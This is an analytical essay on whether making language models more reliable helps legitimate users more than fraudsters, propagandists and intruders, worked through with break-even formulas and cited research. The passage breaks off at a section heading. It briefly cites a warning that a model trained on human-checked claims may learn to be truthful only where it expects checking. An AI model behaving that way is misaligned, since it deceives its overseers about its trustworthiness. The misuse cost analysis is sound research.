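# Does improving AI reliability favor legitimate users over malicious ones?

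## The question and the meaning of reliability

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and carry out tasks on a computer, and some of what they produce is wrong. How much an error matters depends on the use. Suppose a fraudster uses a model that is right 90% of the time to write 100,000 emails that pose as messages from a bank. About 10,000 of them would contain an error, such as the wrong name for the bank's app, but most recipients would have ignored the email anyway, so the errors would do the fraudster little harm. If a pharmacist used the same model to check doses against patients' records, a tenth of its answers would be wrong, and any of those could injure someone. Because the wrong answers look just like the right ones, the pharmacist would have to recheck every dose and would save no work.

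If a developer then raises the figure from 90% to 99.9%, the pharmacist may gain a usable tool, while the fraudster gains slightly tidier emails. Some people argue from cases like this that making AI more reliable mostly helps honest users, and that anyone worried about AI's harms should welcome it.

### The claim and its rival

The claim that better reliability favors legitimate users has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, almost all of the gain goes to legitimate users, because malicious users already have all the reliability they need. In the weak form, legitimate users get most of the gain and malicious users get some. One important kind of misuse that model errors now hold back would refute the strong form. The weak form could survive several such cases, but whether it holds depends on what one counts as gain. Legitimate users could get 95% of the money and time saved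 while the remaining 5% went to uses that caused the worst harms.

The idea that better reliability would favor legitimate users is about as old as ChatGPT. In December 2022, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, wrote in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that legitimate applications would probably stay limited unless accuracy improved, since even a 10% failure rate is too high for many of them. They added that spammers were already delighted. A few months later, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) wrote in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that a model's tendency to make things up confidently is a problem for most practical uses, but for scams it is "not a bug but a feature", because it lets the model continue the conversation whatever the victim says.

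Both pieces also give reasons to doubt that reliability favors legitimate users. Narayanan and Kapoor listed legitimate tasks that tolerate errors well, such as debugging, where the programmer can easily check the answer, and fiction, where truth doesn't matter. Tolerance for errors therefore doesn't neatly separate honest uses from dishonest ones. Schneier and Raghavan argued that scams were limited by the weeks or months of labor it takes to talk a victim into sending money, not by the first email. A model that forgets its own invented biography in the third week presumably risks losing the scammer that money.

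The rival claim is that reliability is just general ability, and that it helps everyone, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will make fewer in both a hospital's records and a burglar's plans. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reject the first part of this claim for any imperfect model, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept it for a perfect model, which would be right every time and justified in its confidence.

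That reply shows that reliability and ability can be separated in theory, but it leaves open who benefits when reliability improves. A second argument for the rival claim is that the most dangerous misuse may need reliability more than ordinary work does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, in a discussion of sudden jumps in AI ability, that its main areas of severe risk involve complex plans, which a system can carry out only if it performs reliably. When a plan has many dependent steps, one bad step can spoil everything after it. Mass mailing, where each email is independent, would then be an unrepresentative example of misuse.

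Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a parallel argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people give them. A powerful system that does what its user wants avoids the danger of misalignment, but creates a danger of misuse if the user wants a catastrophe. They argue that alignment methods could in principle leave misuse risk unchanged, but that many current methods plausibly increase it. Similarly, some ways of improving reliability could be much safer than others.

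Part of the dispute comes from treating separate issues as one. Greater reliability can make a new use possible, as it does for the pharmacist, or slightly improve a use that is already profitable, as it does for the fraudster. Even a slight improvement can matter if the fraud is large enough. Another issue, which mostly affects what to fund, is whether researchers can raise reliability without raising general ability. If they cannot, funding reliability also means funding everything else that a more capable model can do. *Safetywashing* (2024) studied this statistically by measuring how closely scores on tests of truthfulness, calibration and other properties track scores on tests of general ability.

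### What reliability consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. This definition applies whether or not the user's purpose is good, so a model that writes a convincing extortion note every time someone asks for one is reliable for an extortionist. If reliability favors legitimate users, it must be because of how they use AI.

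Accuracy, the simplest ingredient of reliability, is the share of answers or tasks that a model gets right. A hallucination is one kind of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood, which excludes errors that would not mislead anybody, such as a misspelled greeting. In the paper's example, a leading model was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. If the pharmacist's model misreads the patient's weight from the record, the hallucination is intrinsic, whereas an invented maximum dose is extrinsic.

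Abstention, which means declining to answer or replying "I don't know" instead of guessing, complicates any comparison of error rates. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error but is useless. In practice, tests more often distort the comparison in the opposite direction, by rewarding guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

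Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Most users need more than calibration. Rabanser and colleagues add a second property, discrimination, which is whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

To see how these ideas differ, suppose two models, Flat and Split, each answer 100 questions and get 90 right. Flat gives every answer a confidence of 90%. Split gives 80 answers a confidence of 100%, and all 80 are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 50%, and 10 are right.

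| | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | none | none |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one (ties count half) | 50% | 94% |
| Wrong answers left after a user checks and corrects 20 | 8 on average | 0 |

Both models are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but only Split shows the user which answers to check. The pharmacist can recheck its 20 doubtful answers, correct the 10 wrong ones and finish with 100 right. Rechecking 20 of Flat's answers catches about two errors and leaves eight. If the developer trains Split to abstain on the 20 doubtful questions, it will give 80 answers, all correct, but its accuracy score will fall from 90 to 80.

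The example is also the most favorable case for the claim that improving reliability favors legitimate users. Replacing Flat with Split greatly helps someone who was going to check the output, but barely helps someone who was going to send all 100 answers regardless. Malicious users don't always fall into the second group, though. An intruder in a computer network, where one wrong command can set off an alarm, benefits from a warning as much as the pharmacist does.

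A model is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service agent that, under the same policy, approves the same refund request three times out of five and denies it twice. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

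Accuracy doesn't measure consistency either. A steady system might succeed on the same nine tasks out of ten in every run, while an erratic one has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task in each run. Both are 90% accurate, but the steady system scores 1 for consistency and the erratic system scores 0.64. Over five runs, the steady system succeeds all five times on 90% of the tasks, while the erratic system does so on only 59%, if its errors are independent. The steady system's owner can also find the task that always fails and give it to a person.

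For somebody who can retry, however, the erratic system is better. It will almost certainly complete any given task at least once in five attempts, whereas the steady one will never complete its tenth task. A user who can tolerate failed attempts and can tell which attempt worked may therefore have little need for consistency. Some attackers are in this position, as is a programmer with a good set of automatic tests.

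Engineers use "reliability" more broadly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers robustness (how performance changes when a user rephrases a request or a tool breaks) and safety (how often a system violates its constraints, and with what consequences). Those properties matter a good deal for deployment, but the argument about who benefits depends mainly on whether a model is right, whether it is right every time, and whether it signals when it may be wrong.

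### Who reviews the output

How much reliability a use requires depends on whether someone can catch an error before it has consequences. In augmentation, a model assists a person who reviews the output before it takes effect, as when a programmer reads suggested code. In automation, the output takes effect without review, as when a customer service chatbot issues a refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe the human reviewer as a backstop, because an inconsistent suggestion is annoying but a person still judges it before it is used. Without a reviewer, the service's error rate is the model's error rate. A system that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable for autonomous work. AI agents need even more reliability because they take actions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people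 have fewer chances to step in before an agent's failure does damage.

Review also takes effort. Narayanan and Kapoor noted early on in their newsletter that a programmer can usually confirm a bug quickly once a model has pointed it out, but checking a whole generated program for bugs might take longer than writing it by hand. When verifying the output takes nearly as much effort as doing the work, augmentation is no longer worthwhile, and only a more reliable model will help.

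*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that high error rates force people to guide AI step by step and review every important output. A reliable and independent system could work faster and at a larger scale than people can supervise. This argument applies to attackers as well as defenders, and an attacker with a small staff might gain a lot from a model that needs no supervision.

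Mass fraud appears to be an exception to the rule that automation demands high reliability, since it works even when the model errs often and nobody reviews its emails. A failed email usually just goes unanswered, so the fraudster loses little. Any operator's decision depends on the break-even reliability, the success rate above which the gains from a use exceed the losses. The absence of a reviewer raises that rate only where errors harm someone who matters to the operator.

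### Malicious, legitimate and careless

"Legitimate" and "malicious" describe what a person intends, not the output or the outcome. The output may be identical in both cases, since a charity and a swindler could each use a model to draft a warm, persuasive letter asking for money. The outcome can be harmful even when the person's intentions are decent, because people cause harm through carelessness.

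The word "misuse" is confusing because it sometimes covers accidental harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates accidental from intentional harm but applies the word to both, including a user who relies on a model's wrong medical advice and an attacker who tricks a model into writing malicious code. The debate about reliability needs the narrower sense, in which misuse is deliberate. The person who trusted the bad advice is then a legitimate user harmed by an error, and a more reliable model would have helped them.

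Legitimate users sometimes rely on AI when it is too unreliable for the task. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, mentions invented citations in legal filings, historical errors in published news content, and editing tools that introduced wrong terminology. Presumably few of the people responsible meant to deceive anyone. Better reliability therefore benefits legitimate use in two ways. It allows uses that errors had ruled out, and it reduces the damage from uses that went ahead when they should not have.

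The second benefit is less secure than it sounds, because people tend to check a model less when it is nearly always right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "automation bias", a tendency to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, warned that if developers train a model to tell the truth by having people check its claims, and the model can predict which claims they will check, it may learn to be truthful only about those. It would then look more trustworthy than it is, which would harm careless users most.

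### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks can test many models on the same tasks and measure accuracy separately from calibration, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Controlled experiments can show that a model caused a difference, but the law and research ethics restrict experiments on the most dangerous uses. Usage records and case reports show what people did, but they contain little about projects that someone dropped because the model was too unreliable, and they cover only the malicious operators whom someone noticed.

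## How much error a use can bear: the theory

### The break-even success rate

Four numbers decide whether a use of AI pays for the person who runs it. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *G* the gain from a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *c* the cost of each attempt, whether it succeeds or fails. An average attempt brings in *pG*, loses (1 − *p*)*L* and costs *c*. Setting the total above zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even reliability:

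*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

In a mass fraud where each victim pays $200, sending an email might cost the fraudster one cent, and a failed email another cent on average because providers sometimes block accounts. The fraud breaks even at a success rate of 0.02/200.01, or about one victim per 10,000 emails (0.01%). For a service that gives unchecked dosing advice, each query might cost $1, a right answer might save $50 of a pharmacist's time, and a wrong one might cost an average of $100,000 in injury and compensation. This use breaks even at a success rate of 100,001/100,050, or about 99.95%, so it can tolerate only about one error in 2,000 answers. The dollar figures are invented, but doubling or halving any of them hardly narrows the gap between the two rates.

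The *p* in the formula is the operator's rate of success, which can differ a lot from the model's accuracy. Most people ignore even a flawless scam email. If one in 1,000 people pays after receiving a sound email, and nobody pays after a botched one, the fraudster breaks even when 10% of the model's emails are sound. If only one in 8,000 pays, 80% of the emails must be sound, so the fraudster needs a fairly good model.

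*G* also needs care, because it should count only the gain over whatever the operator would otherwise do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI watched online forums for misuse of GPT-2, an early language model. People discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had started writing the code. This is surprising if spam can succeed at almost any error rate. One likely explanation is that spammers already had templates, which are free and always coherent, so an adequate model added nothing. The people discussing misuse also seemed to know little about machine learning.

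### Making a use possible and improving one that pays

The table shows the average profit per attempt in the two cases as the model improves, assuming that one recipient in 1,000 pays after a sound email.

| Model's reliability | Fraud, per email | Unchecked dosing advice, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 cents | −$9,956 |
| 99.9% | 18 cents | −$51 |
| 99.99% | 18 cents | $39 |

Nobody who bore the losses would run the dosing service at 90% reliability, or even at 99.9%. The service becomes viable only with the last improvement, so all of its benefit comes from that step. The fraud was already profitable at 90%, and the full improvement in reliability makes it about 12% more profitable.

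The claim that reliability favors legitimate users often depends on dismissing that 12%. Once a use is worth attempting, any rise in *p* increases the value of each attempt by (*G* + *L*) times that rise. The fraudster gains two cents an email, or about $2 million over 100 million emails. A dosing service at 99.99% would have to answer about 50,000 questions to create as much value, and the fraudster's $2 million is taken from other people.

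The formula also assumes that operators care only about averages, which may not hold for legitimate users. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an article on letting AI agents work with company data, argues that companies look at the worst case, because the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes while a failure such as a deleted production database is sudden and hard to reverse. A higher average success rate therefore doesn't persuade them while a catastrophe remains plausible. If so, some legitimate uses will stay blocked well after they have passed break-even, and unblocking them will require developers to limit the damage from errors as well as the number of errors.

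Criminals with little money have a similar problem. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each target and succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. The attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run.

### Scams and the cost of labor

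Schneier and Raghavan are right that hallucination doesn't hurt a scammer. This follows from the definition of *p*, since the scammer succeeds when the victim pays, and an invented story about a frozen inheritance works as well as a true one. Schneier and Raghavan's larger argument, though, is about *c* and builds on Herley's paper.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to know why scammers name a country that everyone associates with scams. In his model, a share *d* of the population would pay if attacked. Attacking one of them brings a net gain of *G*, and attacking anyone else loses the cost of the attack, *C*. Attacking everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*), which is the break-even formula for someone whose only loss is the wasted effort. If 1% of people would pay, the net gain from each success has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attack.

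Sending the first email costs almost nothing, so Herley counts the attack as beginning only when somebody replies and the scammer has to write back. A person who corresponds for two weeks and then gets suspicious is a false positive, and the scammer has wasted the work of writing to them. An absurd email puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer doesn't waste time on the rest. It loses some people who would have paid, but Herley argues that the total profit is higher.

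The break-even rate of 0.01% therefore applies only to the first stage of a scam like this. If the correspondence takes $20 of labor and a victim pays $200, then 10% of the people who reply must eventually pay, a thousand times the first-stage rate. Schneier and Raghavan expected language models to take over the correspondence, letting one scammer with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. If each conversation cost 20 cents, break-even would fall to 0.1%, and the scammer could drop the absurd story and pursue people who will probably back out.

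This scammer does need a reliable model, in the sense that it stays in character and doesn't contradict itself. Otherwise a person has to watch over it, which pushes the cost back up. Stopping the model from stating false facts would therefore hardly help the scammer, but making it more coherent over weeks of conversation would help a good deal.

Other crimes have bottlenecks that no language model removes. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that a thief with a stolen bank password still has to get the money out, and banks can reverse most transfers when they discover the fraud. The thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle one or two transactions. As a result, stolen passwords reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. If the thief lacks mules, a more reliable way of stealing passwords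 produces more passwords but hardly any more money, as the claim about legitimate users would predict.

### Propaganda and the human reviewer

Covert propaganda fits the claim less well. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) compares paying people to write social media posts with paying them to review a model's drafts. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, a reviewer must read 1/*p* drafts on average to find a usable one. Ignoring running costs, the model saves money when people can review posts more than 1/*p* times as fast as they can write them. If they can review five posts in the time it takes to write one, more than 20% of the model's drafts must be usable.

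*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), by a co-author of that report, estimates the savings in detail. Musser took wages and output from press reports about Russian propaganda firms, where people wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour for roughly $1.40 to $9.50. He assumed that people review posts two to ten times as fast as they write them, and ran the calculation for 10,000 combinations of these figures. On average, using a language model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it cut the cost of each post by more than 67% and saved over $3 million in a campaign of 10 million posts.

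So the propagandist's break-even point is low, as the claim predicts, but the savings beyond it are large. They shrink as reliability rises, because the amount of reviewing is proportional to 1/*p*. Raising *p* from 25% to 50% halves the reviewing, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by only 9%. A propagandist who keeps the reviewers therefore gains little from the last few points of reliability.

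The bigger change comes if the propagandist can dismiss the reviewers. When OpenAI assessed how people might misuse GPT-3, its 2020 model, it considered a disinformation bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time. Such a bot needs less human labor, but somebody still has to filter out the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. OpenAI had found that low- and medium-skilled criminals were experimenting little with language models and had not deployed them successfully, but it warned that significant improvements in reliability could change that. A year earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had reported that GPT-2 still needed significant human oversight to produce consistently convincing messages. OpenAI had released that model in stages over nine months, partly because the larger versions were better at writing coherent text.

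Goldstein and colleagues make the same argument about skill. Using an unreliable model takes skilled operators, who may be scarce, so a more reliable model lets less skilled propagandists work with less oversight. They allow for exceptions, such as a bot that sometimes posts nonsense but may still work well if the aim is only to cause chaos around a topic.

Even a 1% rate of incoherent posts presumably matters to propagandists because one such post can expose the account. If an account posts 200 times and each post has a 1% chance of being incoherent, the chance that none of them is incoherent is only 13%. At 0.1% per post, it is 82%. Current models rarely become incoherent in a short post, so propagandists have probably already had most of the gain from better reliability. The remaining gain is likely to be in personas that hold long conversations or keep up an identity for months.

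### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

Many operators can try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Retrying doesn't lower the break-even rate, because every attempt costs *c* and risks *L*. But it makes an unreliable model good enough for anyone who can recognize a success and loses little when an attempt fails. A hacker rehearsing on a private copy of the target's software meets both conditions, but a doctor treating a patient usually doesn't.

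In practice, retries help less than the formula implies, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. In 83% of cases, all the runs of a task had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. In the extreme case, the steady system described earlier, a 20% success rate is still 20% after ten attempts.

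A task can bear little error when it has many steps and all of them must succeed. If a model independently gets each of *k* steps right with probability *p*, it finishes the task with probability *p*^*k*. With 50 steps, a model that is right 95% of the time on each step finishes 8% of its tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 61%. The same calculation applies to legitimate tasks, such as preparing a tax return, and malicious ones, such as a break-in.

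Small improvements can therefore make much longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would look hardly any better on a test of single steps than one with 99%. But it has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps, compared with about 69 for the less accurate model.

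In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a model of this kind fitted METR's results on about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this assumption, a user who requires 90% success can hand over tasks only about a seventh as long as a user who accepts 50%, and a user who requires 99% can hand over tasks only about a seventieth as long. If the trend at the time continued, the user who requires 99% would be able to hand over tasks of any given length about four years after the user who accepts 50%.

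People who tolerate more errors can delegate long tasks sooner, and some of them are criminals, which complicates the claim that reliability favors legitimate users. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task that each user can delegate, so the more tolerant users keep the same proportional lead.

It is unsettled how closely real agents follow this arithmetic. In a later post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. Zhao replies that METR's curves can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant or rising. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured individual steps and found that, contrary to Ord's conclusion, average accuracy fell from 58% in the first third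 of long runs to 44% in the last third. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the research, describes independent errors as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law, and concludes that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course. The figures of 8% and 61% are best read as a baseline.

Runs fail partly because agents don't notice their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent that did act on such evidence could complete a much longer chain of steps with the same error rate per step, whether it was repairing a network or attacking one.

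### What checking changes

When a model makes several attempts at a task, a check shows which one worked. In a chain of steps, a check lets the operator redo a bad step before it spoils the rest. Suppose that each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time. Without checks, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is 8%. If a check catches every failure and the model gets one more try at each failed step, the chance rises to 88%. If the check catches only half of the failures, it rises to 26%.

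Checking also lowers the break-even accuracy for a single answer, because it prevents some of the losses. Suppose a pharmacist spends $10 of time reviewing each dosing answer and catches 99% of the errors. The expected loss from an error drops from $100,000 to $1,000, and the break-even accuracy falls from 99.95% to about 96.3%. If the pharmacist grows complacent and catches only 90% of the errors, the break-even accuracy rises to 99.6%. If reviewing an answer costs $49 or more of the $50 that the answer saves, no level of accuracy makes the reviewed service worth running.

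An easy check can substitute for a reliable model, so reliability mostly benefits people who have no easy way to check the output. They include both legitimate and malicious users. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a propagandist may wait months to learn whether a false persona has aroused suspicion. Some users of both kinds do have an easy check. A thief learns at once whether a stolen password works, and a programmer learns almost as quickly whether a test passes.

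### What a warning is worth

A model that signals when it may be wrong gives its user a kind of check that takes no extra work. The value of that signal depends on *L*. Split, for example, gives 80 sure answers, all right, and 20 doubtful ones, half of them wrong. This example assumes that a right answer is worth $50 and ignores the cost of queries.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Best policy without the warnings | Best policy with them | Value of the warnings |
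|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | use all 100 | use all 100 | $0 |
| $100 | use all 100, for $3,500 | use the 80, for $4,000 | $500 |
| $100,000 | use none | use the 80, for $4,000 | $4,000 |

The warnings are worth nothing to a user whose loss from an error (*L*) is no bigger than the gain from a success (*G*), because that user would act on the doubtful answers anyway. When *L* is between *G* and 9*G*, the value of the warnings rises with *L* and equals 10(*L* − *G*). Above 9*G*, it stays at 80*G*, because without the warnings the user would not act on any of the answers.

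The result in the last row of the table holds only if the confident answers are never wrong. If one in 1,000 were wrong, each would carry an expected loss of $100, twice what it could earn, and the pharmacist would go back to using none of them. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for an AI agent deciding whether to verify a stored fact. An imperfect check is useful only when the loss from acting on a false fact falls in a middle range. Whatever the check shows, the agent acts if the loss is below that range and abstains if it is above. For example, if a fact has a 10% chance of being false, a check is right 90% of the time and abstaining costs $50, the check is useless for losses below $100 or above about $4,100. The users with the most to lose therefore gain a great deal from warnings, but only if the warnings are very accurate.

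Scammers would benefit greatly from accurate judgments about their targets. In Herley's model, the scammer scores people by how likely they are to pay. Suppose one person in 100,000 would pay, and a successful attack brings in 100 times what an attack costs. A scammer who can pick the likelier victim out of a pair 95% of the time does best by attacking about 3.5% of the people who would pay. At 99%, it becomes profitable to attack about 32% of them, nine times as many. Herley thought such accuracy was out of reach because a scammer would need many past victims to learn from and couldn't find them without already having that accuracy. A general-purpose model that could judge gullibility from a single reply would remove that obstacle.

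### Malicious users with much to lose

Herley assumed that online criminals run a negligible risk of arrest, so their main loss is wasted effort. Other malicious users can lose much more from a mistake. Some will lose their access or their freedom if they are noticed. Some have only one chance, such as a fraudster sending a forged instruction to a finance director who will be on guard after the first odd message. Others, such as someone trying to make a biological weapon, might be working with materials they can't easily replace.

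Suppose an intruder stands to gain $1 million from a company's network, would lose $200,000 worth of tools and access if detected, and spends $1,000 on the attempt. The intrusion breaks even at a success rate of about 17%. If it takes 50 steps and any failed step gives the intruder away, breaking even requires a success rate of about 96.5% per step. At 95% per step, the intruder loses an average of about $109,000 per attempt, and at 99% the intruder gains about $525,000. The four-point improvement makes the crime viable, just as a better model makes the dosing service viable. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which an AI agent did most of the hacking, was a similar chain of dependent steps.

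Propagandists sometimes belong in this group too. Goldstein and colleagues describe a news site about Syria that Russian military intelligence ran behind invented journalists. The journalists began to plagiarize one another, and when an editor at another publication asked about it, the strange reply led the editor to investigate and expose the site. One clumsy article can undo years of work on an operation like that.

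Reliability also makes such users harder to catch. In Musser's model, a company that monitors its AI service has some chance of detecting the propagandist with each output, usable or not. A more reliable model produces fewer unusable drafts, so each post takes fewer requests and carries less risk of detection. Musser found that a 10% chance of detection per output would remove any reason to use the monitored model. The deterrent is much weaker when the propagandist can switch to a freely downloadable model, even one that performs somewhat worse.

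Better policing raises *L*, which makes a crime less attractive. But it also raises the reliability that the criminal needs, so model errors are more likely to be what deters the crime. The crimes that a society polices best may therefore be the ones that increase most when models become more reliable.

### Who bears the loss

*L* includes only the operator's loss, not other people's. People running mass fraud can tolerate errors partly because they don't care what happens to the recipients. A legitimate firm can tolerate them too if it avoids paying for its mistakes. Suppose the company behind the dosing service disclaims liability and pays only $100 for each $100,000 injury. Its break-even rate drops from 99.95% to about 67%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, each answer earns the company an average of $34 and causes $10,000 of expected harm to patients.

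*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this will become more common. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result rises when feedback is slow and experts are scarce. Firms then have a strong incentive to deploy systems without checking them and to let hidden risks build up.

Low tolerance for error therefore comes more from liability and conscience than from running a legal business. Where liability and conscience are weak, greater reliability doesn't enable a new use, because the firm is already using the AI, but it does protect the public. Raising the negligent service's reliability from 90% to 99.9% cuts the expected harm from $10,000 to $100 an answer, a far larger benefit than any the firm itself receives. In fraud, greater reliability harms the public, since a higher success rate means more victims.

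### When the claim holds

Better reliability favors legitimate users when it helps them more than it adds to misuse. It can help by carrying their uses past break-even or by reducing the harm from uses that began too early. A use will pass break-even only if errors are the actual obstacle and the improvement is large enough to reach the threshold, which may be 99.95% or higher. For misuse to grow little, malicious operators must either be far above their own threshold already, and few enough that small gains per attempt don't add up to much, or lack something a better model can't supply, such as money mules.

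Template-based email fraud comes close to meeting these conditions. Long scams and covert personas don't meet them if the model becomes consistent enough to work without human supervision, and neither do intrusions in which one bad step exposes the operator. The strong form of the claim can't be true if uses like these are common or very harmful. The weak form can still be true, but that depends on how many uses of each kind lie just beyond the reach of current models, which can't be determined from the formula. It also depends on which part of reliability improves. Truthfulness and well-placed warnings do little for most of the malicious users described here, except those who can't tolerate a mistake, while the ability to carry out a long task without supervision helps nearly all of them.

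## What benchmarks show about reliability and general ability

Developers can improve a model's truthfulness and warnings without making it better at unsupervised work only if those parts of reliability can improve separately from general ability, meaning broad skill across tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Otherwise, any gain would also extend to abilities that help an attacker. *Safetywashing* measured how closely dangerous knowledge follows general ability in chat models available in 2024. One of its tests covered knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks. The rank correlation between general ability and scores on the three parts of that test was between 0.81 and 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order.

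Benchmarks give only indirect evidence about whether developers can improve reliability separately from general ability. Because they compare finished models, they can show that two equally able models differ in calibration or consistency, but not that training one property left the others unchanged.

### Why trained models make errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and in post-training the developer turns it into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

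Their argument links writing to judging. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile: it counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above some cutoff, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of errors when it writes is tied to its rate of errors when it sorts:

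error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. This ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. *δ* measures miscalibration at the cutoff, and pretraining tends to push it toward zero. So a pretrained model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones must often generate false ones.

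Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Other errors come from a lack of skill. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Here the gain in reliability is a gain in ability. But when a model doesn't know someone's birthday, the developer can either teach it the date or teach it to say that it doesn't know. The second option makes the model more reliable without making it more knowledgeable. In the extreme case, a program that looked up answers in a fixed list, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to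 everything else would never hallucinate.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

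They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above *t*, which is the break-even rule with a gain of one point and no cost per attempt. The penalty would be one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. For the dosing service, which breaks even at about 99.95%, it would be about 2,000 points.

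Stating the threshold matters because users differ in how much harm an error does them. The same model can then guess freely for a user who says that errors do little harm and hold back for one who says that they are serious. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and no single model can suit everyone. Kalai and colleagues want the thresholds in mainstream tests, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test won't change much if every prominent leaderboard still rewards bluffing. Giving models a search engine doesn't solve this, since guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing.

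If this is right, some of current models' unreliability is a habit that developers could train away without making the models smarter. But the argument is theoretical and gives little indication of how much of the unreliability comes from habit and how much from lack of knowledge.

### An early attempt to measure separability

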